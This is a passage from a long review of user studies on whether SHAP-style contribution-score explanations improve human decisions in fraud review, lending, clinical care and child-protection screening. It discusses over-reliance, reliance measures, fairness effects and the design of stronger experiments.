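The experiments of 2021 and 2024 left open whether another version of Shapley values would have worked better. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues compared eight versions, including interventional and conditional values, in 3,735 reviews by 37 people. Each participant saw cases with different versions, and some with no explanation, in random order and without knowing which version they were seeing. A fixed order could have made the later versions look faster to use, because participants sped up as they reviewed more cases, although their accuracy did not improve.

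The study provides less evidence about professional analysts than its size suggests, because only five of the 37 participants were professional fraud analysts and only one of the five datasets was about fraud. The others covered loans, home equity credit, income and pregnancy risks. The researchers also combined all participants and datasets in one statistical model. Most participants already knew Shapley values, so the results mainly describe people with some technical training.

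The researchers report effects as odds ratios, where 1 means no change from seeing the prediction without an explanation. Participants could judge clarity only when there was an explanation, so for clarity, 1 is the average across versions.

| Version | Accuracy | Confidence | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional | 0.76 | 1.11 | 1.18 |
| Interventional, with each unknown feature drawn separately | 1.19 | 1.20 | 1.52 |
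| Conditional | 0.99 | 1.58 | 1.23 |
| Comparison with cases near the other outcome | 1.02 | 1.55 | 1.25 |
| Comparison with an average case | 1.05 | 1.49 | 1.17 |

None of the eight versions significantly improved accuracy, but the estimates are again imprecise. If people were right 70% of the time without an explanation, the odds ratio for interventional values implies they would be right 64% of the time with those values. The 95% range is about 55% to 72%, so the effect could be anything from a large loss to a small gain.

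Confidence rose significantly for the bottom three versions in the table. An odds ratio of 1.58 means that if reviewers had given half of their decisions the highest confidence rating without an explanation, they would give it to about 61% with conditional values. For ordinary interventional values, the version best suited to reviewing single predictions, the increase was small and not significant. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues say that explanations consistently increased confidence, which is true only in the sense that every estimate was an increase.

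To compute the scores quickly, the researchers trained neural networks to approximate them. The approximation picked the same top feature as a slower reference calculation 80% of the time for interventional values, but only 63% of the time for conditional values and 53% for comparisons with cases near the other outcome. Participants were more confident with these last two methods, even though the longest bar in the chart often belonged to the wrong feature. Because the study tested rough versions of these two methods, exact versions might have worked differently.

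When the model's prediction was further from the truth by a given amount, participants' odds of a correct decision fell by 81%, but their odds of higher confidence fell by only 20%. This suggests that people often followed wrong predictions without noticing the error. It doesn't show that the explanations caused this, because the analysis did not compare how often people accepted wrong predictions with and without explanations. The researchers warn of automation bias, which they define as more trust without better decisions, but more confidence with unchanged accuracy is only indirect evidence of over-reliance.

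### Technical quality and human judgement

Developers often use automatic measures to choose among explanation methods, since these cost far less than an experiment with reviewers. One common measure is how quickly the model's prediction becomes uncertain as the highest-scoring features are removed from a case. Others check whether the scores stay similar after small changes to the case, or whether a few features receive most of the credit.

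Oliveira e Silva and colleagues tested whether such measures predicted what participants said about each explanation, after adjusting for case difficulty and the participant's experience. None was associated with greater clarity or confidence. Explanations that concentrated the credit on a few features, which many researchers assume are easier to understand, were associated with lower confidence. The charts always showed four features, so concentrated scores did not give participants less to read and may only have made three of the four bars look unimportant.

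The more confident participants were not more accurate, so lower confidence is not necessarily a fault, and the finding doesn't mean that developers should prefer scores spread over many features. The automatic measures can still help find errors in the calculation, but they can't replace a test of reviewers' decisions.

### Building a stronger test

A better experiment would keep the real fraud rate, the real costs and the controls from the 2024 study, and change the order of the arms. With three analysts, it could rotate three sets of payments as follows:

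| | First set of payments | Second set | Third set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst A | Risk score only | Contribution scores | Placebo |
| Analyst B | Contribution scores | Placebo | Risk score only |
| Analyst C | Placebo | Risk score only | Contribution scores |

Every payment appears once in each arm, so an unusually difficult payment can't favour one arm over another. Each arm also comes first, second and third once, which balances out the effects of practice and tiredness. With more analysts, the researchers could repeat the pattern and learn how much the effect varies from person to person.

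A study would need a much larger sample to detect an increase in the share of frauds caught from 49% to 59%. For an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level, each arm would need about 390 frauds if the arms reviewed different payments. At a fraud rate of 15%, that means 2,600 payments per arm, or about 36 hours of reviewing at 50 seconds each. The 500 payments per arm in the 2024 study contained only about 75 frauds. Showing the same payments in every arm would reduce the number needed, but the size of the reduction depends on how similarly the analysts judge them.

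Such a study takes a lot of resources, and Chen and Talwalkar recall that even the smaller one took analysts away from their daily work. *Explanations are a Means to an End* recommends first running a less demanding pilot without explanations to find out what reviewers get wrong. A chart of what moved the model's score might help if reviewers overlook a telling fact that the model has used, but it is unlikely to help if they mostly miss frauds that the model has also scored too low.

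The analysts also told Amarasinghe and colleagues that in live work they regularly learn which of their decisions were wrong, but that they received no such feedback during the experiment. With it, they might learn which contribution scores deserve attention, or learn to ignore them all. The researchers propose giving analysts a training period and a performance review with each kind of screen, then measuring only the decisions that follow. The analysts asked to see how accurate an explanation had been on earlier payments and how it compared with their team's past decisions.

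## Testing the scores with lay reviewers and clinicians

The largest of the fraud experiments had 37 participants, but researchers have tested explanations on thousands of people across many other studies. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, pooled 33 experiments from 27 articles, giving more weight to more precise results. The analysis included only experiments in which people chose between two answers and separate groups worked with and without explanations. This excludes designs like those of the fraud experiments, in which the same analysts used several screens.

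People who saw a prediction with an explanation were 0.52 standard deviations more accurate than people who had no help, but only 0.09 standard deviations more accurate than people who saw the prediction alone.

A standard deviation measures how widely people's results spread around the average. Among the 300 participants in *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues, 2021), the standard deviation of accuracy was about 11 percentage points. The table uses that figure to convert Haag's results into percentage points. Its last column gives the chance that a randomly chosen person with the explanation does better than a randomly chosen person without it, where 50% would mean no difference.

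| Prediction with explanation, compared with | Gain in standard deviations (95% range) | Approximate gain in accuracy | Chance of doing better |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 0.52 (0.28 to 0.76) | 5.7 points | 64% |
| Prediction alone | 0.09 (0.01 to 0.16) | 1.0 point | 53% |
| Prediction alone, feature attributions only | 0.11 (0.02 to 0.19) | 1.2 points | 53% |
| Prediction alone, low risk of bias only | 0.05 (−0.04 to 0.14) | 0.6 points | 51% |

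On average, explanations led to about one more correct decision in every hundred. Most of the improvement over working unaided probably came from seeing the prediction.

Even the small gain may be an overestimate. Haag rated each experiment's risk of bias, checking, for example, whether the researchers had assigned people to groups at random and whether they had dropped participants afterwards. The gain over the prediction alone was 0.05 in experiments with a low risk, 0.11 in those with some concerns and 0.28 in those with a high risk. Without the four high-risk experiments, the pooled gain falls to 0.07 and is no longer statistically significant. Weak methods don't inflate every result, however, because in the comparison with no help, the better experiments found the larger gain.

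The range for the low-risk experiments still includes a gain of about 1.5 points. That might matter to a lender that reviews a million applications a year, if the explanations didn't slow its staff down.

The figure of 0.11 for feature attributions also covers highlighted words and heat maps laid over images, which Haag puts in the same category as bar charts of contribution scores. The figure was 0.07 for explanations based on similar cases and −0.02 for those that show what change would reverse the prediction. The differences between the three types were not significant, so the pooled results give no reason to prefer one.

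### Why single experiments rarely settle the question

An experiment needs about 1,900 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a gain of 0.09. Alufaisan and colleagues had 100 in each, enough to detect a gain of about 0.4. A null result from an experiment that size rules out a large benefit but not a small one.

The participants were lay reviewers recruited online, and each judged 50 people from real records. Half guessed whether a person had a high income, and the other half guessed whether a defendant had reoffended within two years. One group saw only the facts, another also saw a model's prediction, and a third saw the prediction with a rule that explained it. The rule listed facts that were enough to keep the prediction the same even if the other facts changed, so it resembled the scores based on guarantees more than ordinary contribution scores.

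On the income task, seeing the prediction made people more accurate, and adding the rule made no significant difference. On the reoffending task, neither helped. That model was right about 69% of the time, and people without any help were right 64% of the time, so it could not help them much. Participants could tell to some extent when the model was wrong, but those who saw the rule were not significantly better at this.

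### Accepting advice and judging it well

Explanations can raise accuracy in two ways. They may help people tell good predictions from bad ones, or they may simply persuade people to follow the model more often, which helps only if the model deserves it. Suppose a reviewer and a model disagree on 100 cases with two possible answers:

| How often the reviewer follows the model | Correct decisions if the model is right in 60 cases | Correct decisions if the model is right in 40 cases |
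|---|---|---|
| 40% of the time, right or wrong | 48 | 52 |
| 80% of the time, right or wrong | 56 | 44 |
| 80% when it is right, 40% when it is wrong | 72 | 68 |

A persuasive explanation that moved the reviewer from the first row to the second would look helpful with the better model and harmful with the worse one, but the reviewer's judgement would be no better in either case. Only the bottom row shows what people usually hope explanations will do, and an experiment can detect it only by reporting results for correct and incorrect predictions separately.

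Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, asked 283 people recruited online to each look at the records of 15 university students and decide who would drop out. Participants then saw the AI's suggestions, which were right in 11 of the 15 cases, and could change their answers. Some saw no explanation, while others saw the importance of each feature as coloured highlighting in the data table, as a bar chart or as written text.

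Participants were right 65.5% of the time at first and 72.3% after seeing the suggestion, about the same as the AI alone. When the AI disagreed with them, they switched to its answer in 48% of the cases where it was right and 34% of those where it was wrong. The breakdown by format is less encouraging:

| Participants | Switched when the AI was wrong | Switched when the AI was right |
|---|---|---|
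| All | 34% | 48% |
| Text, no experience with AI | 73% | 77% |
| Text, experience with AI | 37% | 51% |
| Bar chart, experience with AI | 59% | 53% |

When suggestions came with text, people without AI experience followed them about three-quarters of the time, almost regardless of whether the suggestions were right. With a bar chart, experienced users switched slightly more often when the AI was wrong than when it was right. These percentages come from small subgroups, and the AI was wrong on only four students, so one misleading case could change them considerably.

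Spillner and colleagues report that people were 4.9 times as likely to switch with a bar chart as with no explanation, and 6.5 times as likely with text, but these figures are ratios of odds, not of probabilities. If 35% of people would switch without an explanation, the ratios imply that about 73% would switch with a bar chart and 78% with text. The estimates are very imprecise, with a 95% range for the bar chart from 1.2 to 20.7.

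Another weakness of the comparison is that the groups received suggestions from different AIs, so the higher switching rates can't be attributed to the format alone. The no-explanation and highlighting groups took part in a first round, in which the researchers wrote the AI's suggestions themselves and worked out matching reasons afterwards. The groups with bar charts and text took part in a second round, which used a real model and real SHAP scores. The two AIs were equally accurate, but they may have made different mistakes, and some of their suggestions may have been easier to believe.

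The experiment's clearest finding is that participants seem to have read the explanations mainly to settle disagreements with the AI. In the second round, the researchers hid an instruction in one explanation asking participants to choose the wrong answer, and 87% didn't follow it. The AI had agreed with everyone's first choice in that case. Across the whole experiment, people spent about half as long on their final decision when the AI agreed with them as when it didn't. A reviewer who makes the same mistake as the model is therefore unlikely to study the chart closely enough to notice.

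### When half the predictions are wrong

Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, tested explanations with a much less reliable model. They asked 200 people whether each of 12 used cars was worth more than $15,000. Participants answered, saw a random forest's prediction and answered again. About half also saw a chart of SHAP scores. The forest was 98% accurate on ordinary test data, so the researchers altered some of its inputs until half the predictions in the experiment were wrong. Participants got no feedback on their performance.

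On average, each participant changed 1.0 correct answers to follow wrong predictions and corrected 0.6 wrong answers by following right ones, so the advice made them slightly less accurate. The correlations published by Matschak and colleagues imply that participants who saw explanations gave up about 0.3 more correct answers each than those who did not, and corrected about 0.1 more wrong ones. Neither difference is statistically significant.

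Matschak and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion, that explanations directly protect people from following wrong predictions but indirectly make them rely on the AI too much. They asked participants how transparent and competent the AI seemed and how responsible they held it for the outcome. People who found the AI more transparent also tended to trust it more and hold it more responsible, and both attitudes were associated with following more wrong predictions. But among people who trusted the AI equally and held it equally responsible, those who found it more transparent followed fewer wrong predictions.

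The experiment supports only part of this account, though all of it is plausible. The researchers randomly assigned the explanations, which made the AI seem somewhat more transparent, but they didn't randomly assign trust or responsibility. People who already trusted the AI may have described it as transparent for that reason, which would produce much the same correlations. The experiment gives a good reason to measure trust and responsibility, but it doesn't show that a SHAP chart makes people accept bad advice.

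### Tasks where explanations helped

Alufaisan and colleagues mention two experiments that found a clear benefit, one by Buçinca and colleagues on judging the fat content of meals from photographs and one by Lai and Tan on spotting fake hotel reviews. They also list experiments that found no benefit or even harm, which covered reoffending and loans, incomes, and property prices (the last by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues).

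One difference is that people can check an explanation against a photograph or a review. If the explanation points to the cheese on a plate, they can look and judge for themselves. If it points to an applicant's debt, they learn that the model weighed debt, but they can't tell from the amount whether this applicant will default. The highlights that helped people match summaries to articles also pointed to something they could check.

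Alufaisan and colleagues also considered whether the type of answer explained the difference. In the successful experiments, people chose between two answers, while in several of the others they gave a number or could revise an earlier answer. Alufaisan and colleagues' own experiment combined a choice between two answers with tables of facts and found no clear benefit, so the type of answer is probably not enough to explain the difference.

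Explanations can also fail to help people who are able to check the material themselves. Haag cites an experiment by Carton, Mei and Resnick in which highlighted words did not help people find comments that a model had wrongly classified as toxic or harmless, though they could read every comment in full. Haag suggests that whether an explanation helps depends on how well it fits the mental work the task requires. This would account for the mixed findings, but so far it does little to help developers predict which explanations will work.

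Doctors may also benefit from explained advice when they can see the evidence themselves. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* reports that doctors who were not specialists in reading X-rays gained considerably from such advice, and that the size of the effect was different for specialists. An explanation can direct a doctor to a particular part of the X-ray. But a doctor who accepted every suggestion without question would also gain from correct advice, so a test of judgement has to include wrong advice.

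### What the anaesthesia study measured

The best-known clinical study of contribution scores involved five anaesthetists. Its preprint, *Explainable machine learning predictions to help anesthesiologists prevent hypoxemia during surgery* (Lundberg, Nair and colleagues, 2017), describes Prescience, a gradient-boosted model that estimates the risk that a patient's blood oxygen will fall too low. The researchers replayed recorded operations to the doctors and asked them to estimate this risk, either before the operation for its whole length or during it for the next five minutes. For half of the cases, each doctor also saw the model's estimate and the factors behind it, but no group saw the estimate without the factors.

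The researchers measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC). This is the chance that someone gives a higher risk to a case where oxygen did fall than to one where it didn't, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Task | Doctors alone | Doctors with Prescience | Prescience alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the operation (198 cases) | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| During the operation (523 moments) | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.81 |

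With the model's help, the doctors closed 70% of the gap between themselves and the model on the first task and 80% on the second. They could have done this by moving their estimates towards the model's without looking at the reasons. Lundberg and colleagues observe that when doctors moved away from the model's estimate, they were more likely to be wrong than right. If the reasons had helped them recognise the model's errors, one would expect them to be right more often than wrong in these cases.

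The improvements were highly significant, but the researchers calculated significance by resampling the cases, not the doctors. The result is therefore good evidence that these five anaesthetists would do better on similar cases, but much weaker evidence that other anaesthetists would.

The preprint also suggests that many of the predicted events may be preventable, because 20% of the predicted risk came from drugs and settings that the anaesthetist controls. But a factor can contribute to the prediction without causing the event. A low breathing volume, for example, may only be an early sign of a problem that changing the ventilator setting would not fix.

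Such tools are still rare in operating theatres eight years after the study appeared in a journal. Wang, Song and Wang (2026), in *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models*, reviewed research up to March 2026 and found that SHAP had become the dominant explanation method, that hospitals still made little use of the models at the bedside, and that the field had no standard way to evaluate explanations.

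### Following advice is not the same as being right

Many clinical studies measure whether doctors follow a system's advice, since this is easier than establishing the right answer. Panigutti, Beretta and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the impact of explanations on advice-taking*, found that advice from a diagnostic system had more influence on healthcare workers when it came with an explanation. This result can't show whether they made better decisions, because more influence is harmful when the advice is worse than the workers' own judgement.

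In a thesis by Orlowska, clinicians reviewed predictions about whether Covid-19 patients should go home or stay in hospital, with explanations based on SHAP or on a small decision tree. They found SHAP easier to understand and more helpful than the tree. They followed 86% of the predictions, but only half of the predictions were correct, so they must have followed at least 72% of the wrong ones. These figures suggest that clinicians relied on the system too much, but the study had no group that saw only the predictions, so we cannot tell how much the explanations contributed.

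### Bars, units and normal values

Clinicians tend to like bar charts of contribution scores once someone has explained the units. For *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, researchers interviewed heart specialists and other cardiovascular staff about several kinds of explanation. The participants praised the bars and colours for giving a quick overview. Several found the axis labels unclear, and one admitted, "I don't know what a SHAP value is," but a short explanation cleared this up.

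Prescience avoids the problem by showing each factor as a multiplier of the odds, the reading that stays exact for scores in log-odds. In the preprint's example, a normal pulse multiplies the patient's odds of low oxygen by 0.75, a low breathing volume by 1.4 and a high body mass index by 1.9. All the other factors together multiply them by 1.2:

0.75 × 1.4 × 1.9 × 1.2 = 2.4.

The patient's odds are therefore 2.4 times the normal level. The model uses thousands of features, but the display shows only three factors individually and combines the rest into one term. Without the combined term, the visible factors would multiply to 2.0, and a doctor who checked the arithmetic would find that the result didn't match the prediction. For the same reason, a loan chart with five bars could include a sixth for all remaining features.

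How many bars to show is still largely a matter of judgement. Matschak and colleagues kept their charts short to avoid overloading people, but they did not compare them with longer ones. The fraud studies did not vary the number either. Developers will have to test what number suits their particular team.

Some of the cardiovascular staff asked for reference lines marking the normal range of each measurement, which contribution scores don't show. Suppose the background data come from a heart clinic where nearly every patient has a high level of NT-proBNP, a blood protein that rises when the heart is under strain. A new patient with an equally high level may get a score close to zero because that level is typical of the comparison group. The score is correct, but without a reference line, a doctor could take the short bar to mean that the level is normal.

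The same interviews show why approval is a poor measure of usefulness. One clinician was pleased that the chart ranked NT-proBNP first, as they would have guessed. Doctors can easily accept a chart that confirms what they expect, but a model can rank the expected feature first and still make the wrong prediction for the patient.

### Written summaries are easier to like

Many lay readers find a SHAP chart hard to understand by itself. *ContextualSHAP* (2025) tested software that uses a language model to add a written explanation to the chart. Lay readers rated the chart's clarity at an average of 1.55 on its own, 2.64 with a generic explanation, and 3.28 with one written for the context. Doctors rated the same three versions at 3.25, 3.9 and 4.2. They preferred short, focused text, while lay readers particularly valued having it in their own language.

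A preference for text can also distort comparisons between methods. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format* (2024) compared SHAP with a simpler method that removes one feature at a time, among members of the public and medical students. People said they understood and trusted the simpler method more. When the researchers accounted for format, the only difference left was between the simpler method as text and SHAP as a chart. Participants were mostly responding to the format, so a company that ran this comparison without controlling for it could have rejected SHAP for the wrong reason.

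Better understanding doesn't necessarily change decisions. According to *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study by Martens and colleagues found that written stories based on SHAP scores greatly improved people's answers to questions about the model's reasoning but had no effect on how often they agreed with the model. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) compares charts with and without text from a language model that reads the chart as an image. It measures how well people feel they understand the system and how much they trust it, but these measures cannot show whether the text leads to better decisions.

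Marusich and colleagues measured decisions directly by asking 320 people to make 20 judgements each about either incomes or students' exam results. Everyone saw a prediction by GPT-4o, an older language model from OpenAI. Three of the four groups also saw an explanation, which the researchers had asked the model to write in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. Participants learned after each decision whether they had been right.

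No style of explanation significantly changed accuracy. The explanations led people to follow the predictions more often, whether the predictions were right or wrong. In the table of 100 disagreements, this is a move from the first row towards the second. The result may not fully apply to summaries of contribution scores, because GPT-4o was explaining its own predictions and nobody had computed which facts actually influenced them.

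### Prose written from the scores

Lukassen and colleagues used real scores, but with language models instead of people as judges. An XGBoost model predicted a household's weekly electricity use, TreeSHAP scored the features, and one of two language models, GPT-4o or DeepSeek-R1, turned the scores into a short text. The same two language models then acted as judges. In one task, they chose which of four ranges the error in each prediction was likely to fall in. All the judges in this comparison also had the features, the scores and figures on the XGBoost model's general accuracy.

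| What the judges also saw | Correct answers | Average confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| No text | 45.0% | 3.81 |
| Text about this week's prediction | 47.9% | 3.95 |
| Text about another week's prediction | 45.8% | 3.90 |

The differences in accuracy could be due to chance. Confidence rose significantly with the right text and almost significantly with the wrong one, and it did not differ significantly between the two. The increase was modest, and in a similar test with the same task it was too small to be significant.

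In another task, Lukassen and colleagues corrupted the past consumption figures, for example by giving cold weeks implausibly low values, and asked the judges whether each prediction was reliable. The judges recognised 30% of the corrupted cases as unreliable without the text, but only 15% with it. On ordinary cases, the text raised the share of correct answers from 95% to 98%. In both situations, judges who had the text were more willing to call a prediction reliable. The text described the scores accurately, but those scores explained a prediction based on false figures, and the fluent account made the result look reasonable. A plain warning that this week's figures were far outside the normal range for the season would probably have been more useful, and the software could produce it without contribution scores.

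## Using the scores to catch wrong or unfair predictions

A person who oversees a model has to accept its correct predictions, override its wrong ones, and notice when the model is flawed. Average accuracy is a poor measure of how well someone does this. Suppose a model is right in 80 of 100 cases, each with two possible answers, and three reviewers decide when to follow it.

| Reviewer | Right predictions rejected (of 80) | Wrong predictions accepted (of 20) | Correct decisions |
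|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting | 2 (2.5%) | 18 (90%) | 80 |
| Moderate | 8 (10%) | 12 (60%) | 80 |
| Sceptical | 16 (20%) | 4 (20%) | 80 |

Accepting a wrong prediction is over-reliance, and rejecting a right one is under-reliance. All three reviewers are exactly as accurate as the model alone, but the trusting reviewer accepts nearly all of its mistakes, while the sceptical one catches most of them and rejects 16 correct predictions. If contribution scores made the trusting reviewer behave like the sceptical one, a comparison of average accuracy would show no effect.

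### Measures of reliance

These percentages can still flatter a reviewer, who may have accepted a right prediction only because it matched an answer they already had in mind. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and describe a newer pair of measures that about half of them used. Both require people to give an answer before they see the prediction:

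- Relative AI reliance covers cases where the person was wrong at first and the model was right. It is the share in which the person switched to the right answer.
- Relative self-reliance covers cases where the person was right at first and the model was wrong. It is the share in which the person kept the right answer.

In the student dropout experiment by Spillner and colleagues, relative AI reliance was 48% and relative self-reliance was 66%. The two figures would add up to 100% for someone who switched to the AI's answer equally often whether it was right or wrong, so the participants' total of 114% shows a modest ability to tell good advice from bad. The total was 94% among experienced AI users who saw a bar chart, though that group was small.

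All these measures judge a decision by how the case turned out. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) objects that this can be unfair to the reviewer. Of the 40 past borrowers with high debt and low income, 24 defaulted and 16 repaid. If a loan officer had followed the model and treated all 40 as defaulters, 16 decisions would count as over-reliance, although nothing on the forms separated the two groups. Fok and Weld would instead judge whether people rely on the model when they can expect it to do better than they would. That is a fairer standard for individual staff. Outcomes are still useful for comparing two screens over many cases, because bad luck should affect both about equally.

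### One chart for right and wrong predictions

The same 40 borrowers show why contribution scores may not help a reviewer catch mistakes. Tree A's scores depend only on the recorded features, the model and the background data, so the 16 borrowers who repaid get the same chart as the 24 who defaulted, with +0.17 for debt and +0.12 for income. To tell the two groups apart, a loan officer needs information that isn't on the form, such as a letter confirming that the applicant is about to start a better-paid job.

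Real models have more features, so fewer cases are identical, but the scores still show what moved the model's output, not whether the output is right. Fok and Weld argue that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it helps people verify the answer. In their clearest example, software reports that a maze has a way out and highlights the route. A person can check the answer by following the line, which is much quicker than searching for a route. If the highlighted route is broken, the answer could still be right, since another route might exist. A long bar for debt doesn't give a reviewer a similar way to check whether an applicant will default.

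To support the argument, Fok and Weld listed 29 tasks from earlier experiments, including the 2021 fraud study. For each, they recorded whether people who received AI advice with explanations did better than both unaided people and the AI alone.

| Could people use the explanation to check the answer? | Tasks | Did people with explained advice beat both? |
|---|---|---|
| No | 21 | No |
| No | 3 | Yes, but so did people who saw only the prediction and its confidence |
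| Yes | 5 | Yes |

This standard is so demanding that the 21 failures include the food and hotel-review experiments, where explanations improved decisions but the AI alone was still more accurate. The pattern is also less conclusive than it looks, because Fok and Weld themselves decided which explanations people could check, and the studies' results were already published. The five successes involved mazes, trivia and other question answering. None used a table of features, so they don't show that any display could achieve the same result for loans.

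An explanation can still help by making a prediction easier to check. If the longest bar is for debt, the loan officer can confirm the balance with the bank and, if someone entered it wrongly, run the model again. But the chart shows only facts that the model used, so it would never prompt the officer to ask about a new job.

### When an absurd reason exposes an error

People can sometimes recognise a bad reason even when they can't verify the answer. Fok and Weld give the example of a model that diagnoses lung cancer from a scan but highlights a mark outside the lung. A loan officer would have similar reason to doubt a prediction if the applicant's customer number had the largest contribution score.

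Fok and Weld cite a few experiments in which explanations revealed errors in this way, mainly when the errors were blatant. One of them, which used images, is among the three tasks in the middle row of the table, where people beat the AI when shown only its prediction and confidence.

An odd reason is also an unreliable sign that a prediction is wrong. A prediction can be wrong even when the reason looks sensible, as with the 16 borrowers who repaid, or right even when the reason looks absurd. Suppose 100 of 1,000 predictions are wrong, and the chart shows an absurd reason for 10 of those and for 20 of the 900 right ones. A reviewer who overrode all 30 would correct 10 errors and create 20 new ones. Reviewing those 30 cases from scratch would work better, but the other 90 errors would still go unnoticed. A lender could estimate the real rates by asking experienced staff to label the reasons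 given for past cases with known outcomes as sensible or absurd.

### Gendered reasons and unfair errors

Reviewers may look in particular for signs that the model relied on someone's sex or race. Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022), in *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, tested whether such signs lead to fairer decisions. They asked 600 lay people to decide whether each of 14 short biographies described a professor or a teacher. Everyone saw the same AI recommendations, eight right and six wrong. All six mistakes fitted a stereotype, with three female professors labelled as teachers and three male teachers as professors.

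One group saw no explanation. For the other two groups, the researchers trained separate models that made the same 14 recommendations based on different words. One model used words related to the job, such as "faculty" and "kindergarten", and the other used words that predict gender, such as "husband" and the pronouns. LIME highlighted the words that most influenced each model's recommendations.

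| | No explanation | Job-related words | Gendered words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 59.5% | 56.9% | 58.0% |
| Gap between women and men in how often participants mistook professors for teachers | 19.3 points | Wider | 9.7 points |
| Average fairness rating of the AI (1 to 5) | – | 3.53 | 2.54 |

The differences in accuracy were not significant. People who saw gendered words overrode more recommendations than people who saw job-related words (4.5 percentage points more, according to *When Should Humans Override AI?*, a university summary by Gallaga), but they were no better at choosing which ones to override. Without explanations, participants mistook 41% of female professors for teachers, compared with 22% of male professors. Showing gendered words halved this gap, partly because participants then made the mistake more often with men. Someone who wants errors to fall equally on women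 and men could reasonably call that an improvement, even without a significant gain in accuracy.

The result for job-related words is more worrying because the recommendations were just as biased, but people found the AI fairer and the gap grew. The same could happen with a credit model that leaves out sex but uses occupation codes closely related to it. A loan officer would see reasons that look legitimate on every chart. To find out whether the model treats women and men differently, the lender has to compare its error rates for the two groups.

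Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, tried showing people group differences directly. They asked 48 lay people to grant or deny parole, first without help or with one of two kinds of AI support, in varying order. In one condition, participants saw a recommendation. In another, they also saw a chart of the model's overall ethnic bias and of each feature's contribution to that bias. The researchers simulated both the recommendations and the charts. Accuracy was about 60% in every condition, but the gap between each participant's accuracy for Black and for white candidates shrank:

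| Condition | Decisions per person | Average gap | Gap expected from chance alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 8 | 26.6 points | About 27 points |
| Recommendation | 16 | 16.7 points | About 19 points |
| Recommendation and bias chart | 32 | 11.1 points | About 14 points |

Daish and colleagues conclude that the charts made decisions fairer, but a percentage based on four candidates from each group varies much more by chance than one based on 16. The last column gives the average gap for people who have no bias and are right 60% of the time, and it falls by about as much as the observed gap. The researchers say that a simulation before the study ruled this problem out, but the published figures follow the pattern expected from chance too closely to support their conclusion. Repeating the study with the same number of decisions in each condition would show whether the charts make decisions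 fairer.

### Call screeners in child protection

Professional reviewers often have information that the model lacks. In the United States, child-protection staff decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate, usually within minutes. In *Sibyl*, Zytek, Liu and colleagues (2021) worked with 19 social workers and supervisors in a Colorado county that was introducing a risk model for these decisions. The model used 461 features to estimate the chance that the authorities would remove a child from home within two years, and converted the result to a score from 1 to 20. In a trial session with past cases, teams that disagreed with the score tended to ignore it. One team said it wanted to know how the model had arrived at the score.

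The researchers then built several displays, including a bar chart of SHAP scores and a tool for changing a feature and rerunning the model. Thirteen screeners used them on cases with real descriptions and synthetic features. They called the bar chart helpful in 92% of their 73 case reviews and the rerun tool helpful in 16%.

Zytek and colleagues could not measure whether the chart improved decisions, because the synthetic cases had no real outcomes. They saw no sign that screeners used it to correct the model's errors. Screeners who doubted a score tended to disregard it, and their most common reason for trusting one was that it agreed with their own view. One screener did notice that the chart showed two parents' missing dates of birth lowering the risk, and could not imagine that this was protective. That was a good reason to question the model, but it didn't show whether the child was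 safe.

A trial on live decisions suggests that screeners can use a score well without seeing the reasons for it. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial of a similar tool in Colorado with 4,681 children. Teams could see a score from 1 to 20 for some families but not for others. Injury-related hospital admissions were 21% lower among children whose scores were available. A broader index of harm was 0.05 standard deviations lower, which was barely significant (p = 0.046). When scores were available, teams did not investigate more families overall, but they investigated more of the children who later came to harm and fewer of those in better health. They did not simply follow the scores.

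Grimon and Mills suggest that the score worked because the teams had information the model lacked. The model relied mainly on a family's past contact with child protection and did not use the new allegation, which the team had just heard. Notes from the discussions suggest that the score drew attention to what had changed in the family. No group in the trial saw contribution scores, so the trial can't show whether adding them would have helped.

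Screeners can also judge for themselves which facts matter. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022) reports that in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which uses another such tool, workers' decisions reduced the racial disparities in the tool's recommendations. One worker there dismissed a ten-year-old prison term as no longer relevant. A contribution chart might prompt more such objections by showing which old facts raised a score, but that would need testing.

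A screener can also be right to override a correct prediction. The Allegheny tool estimates the chance that a judge will order a child's removal from home within two years (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2024), while the screener has to decide whether the current call needs an investigation. *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues, 2022), a study of child-welfare workers on the job, also points to a mismatch between predictions and the workers' own objectives. In the Colorado trial, a family with a long history could get a high score even if the new allegation did not legally amount to abuse. An experiment that counted every rejected prediction as under-reliance would count a screener's correct application of the law as an error.

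### Asking for the reviewer's judgement first

One remedy for over-reliance is to make reviewers commit to an answer before they see the model's. This is a form of cognitive forcing, which makes people think about a case before they can accept advice. In their review, Raees and Papangelis rate cognitive forcing as helpful, citing a 2021 study by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos in which it reduced over-reliance. They rate feature-based explanations and displays of the AI's uncertainty as having no effect. These ratings are only a rough guide because each rests on one or two studies, and 20 of the 22 experiments in the review used people without relevant expertise.

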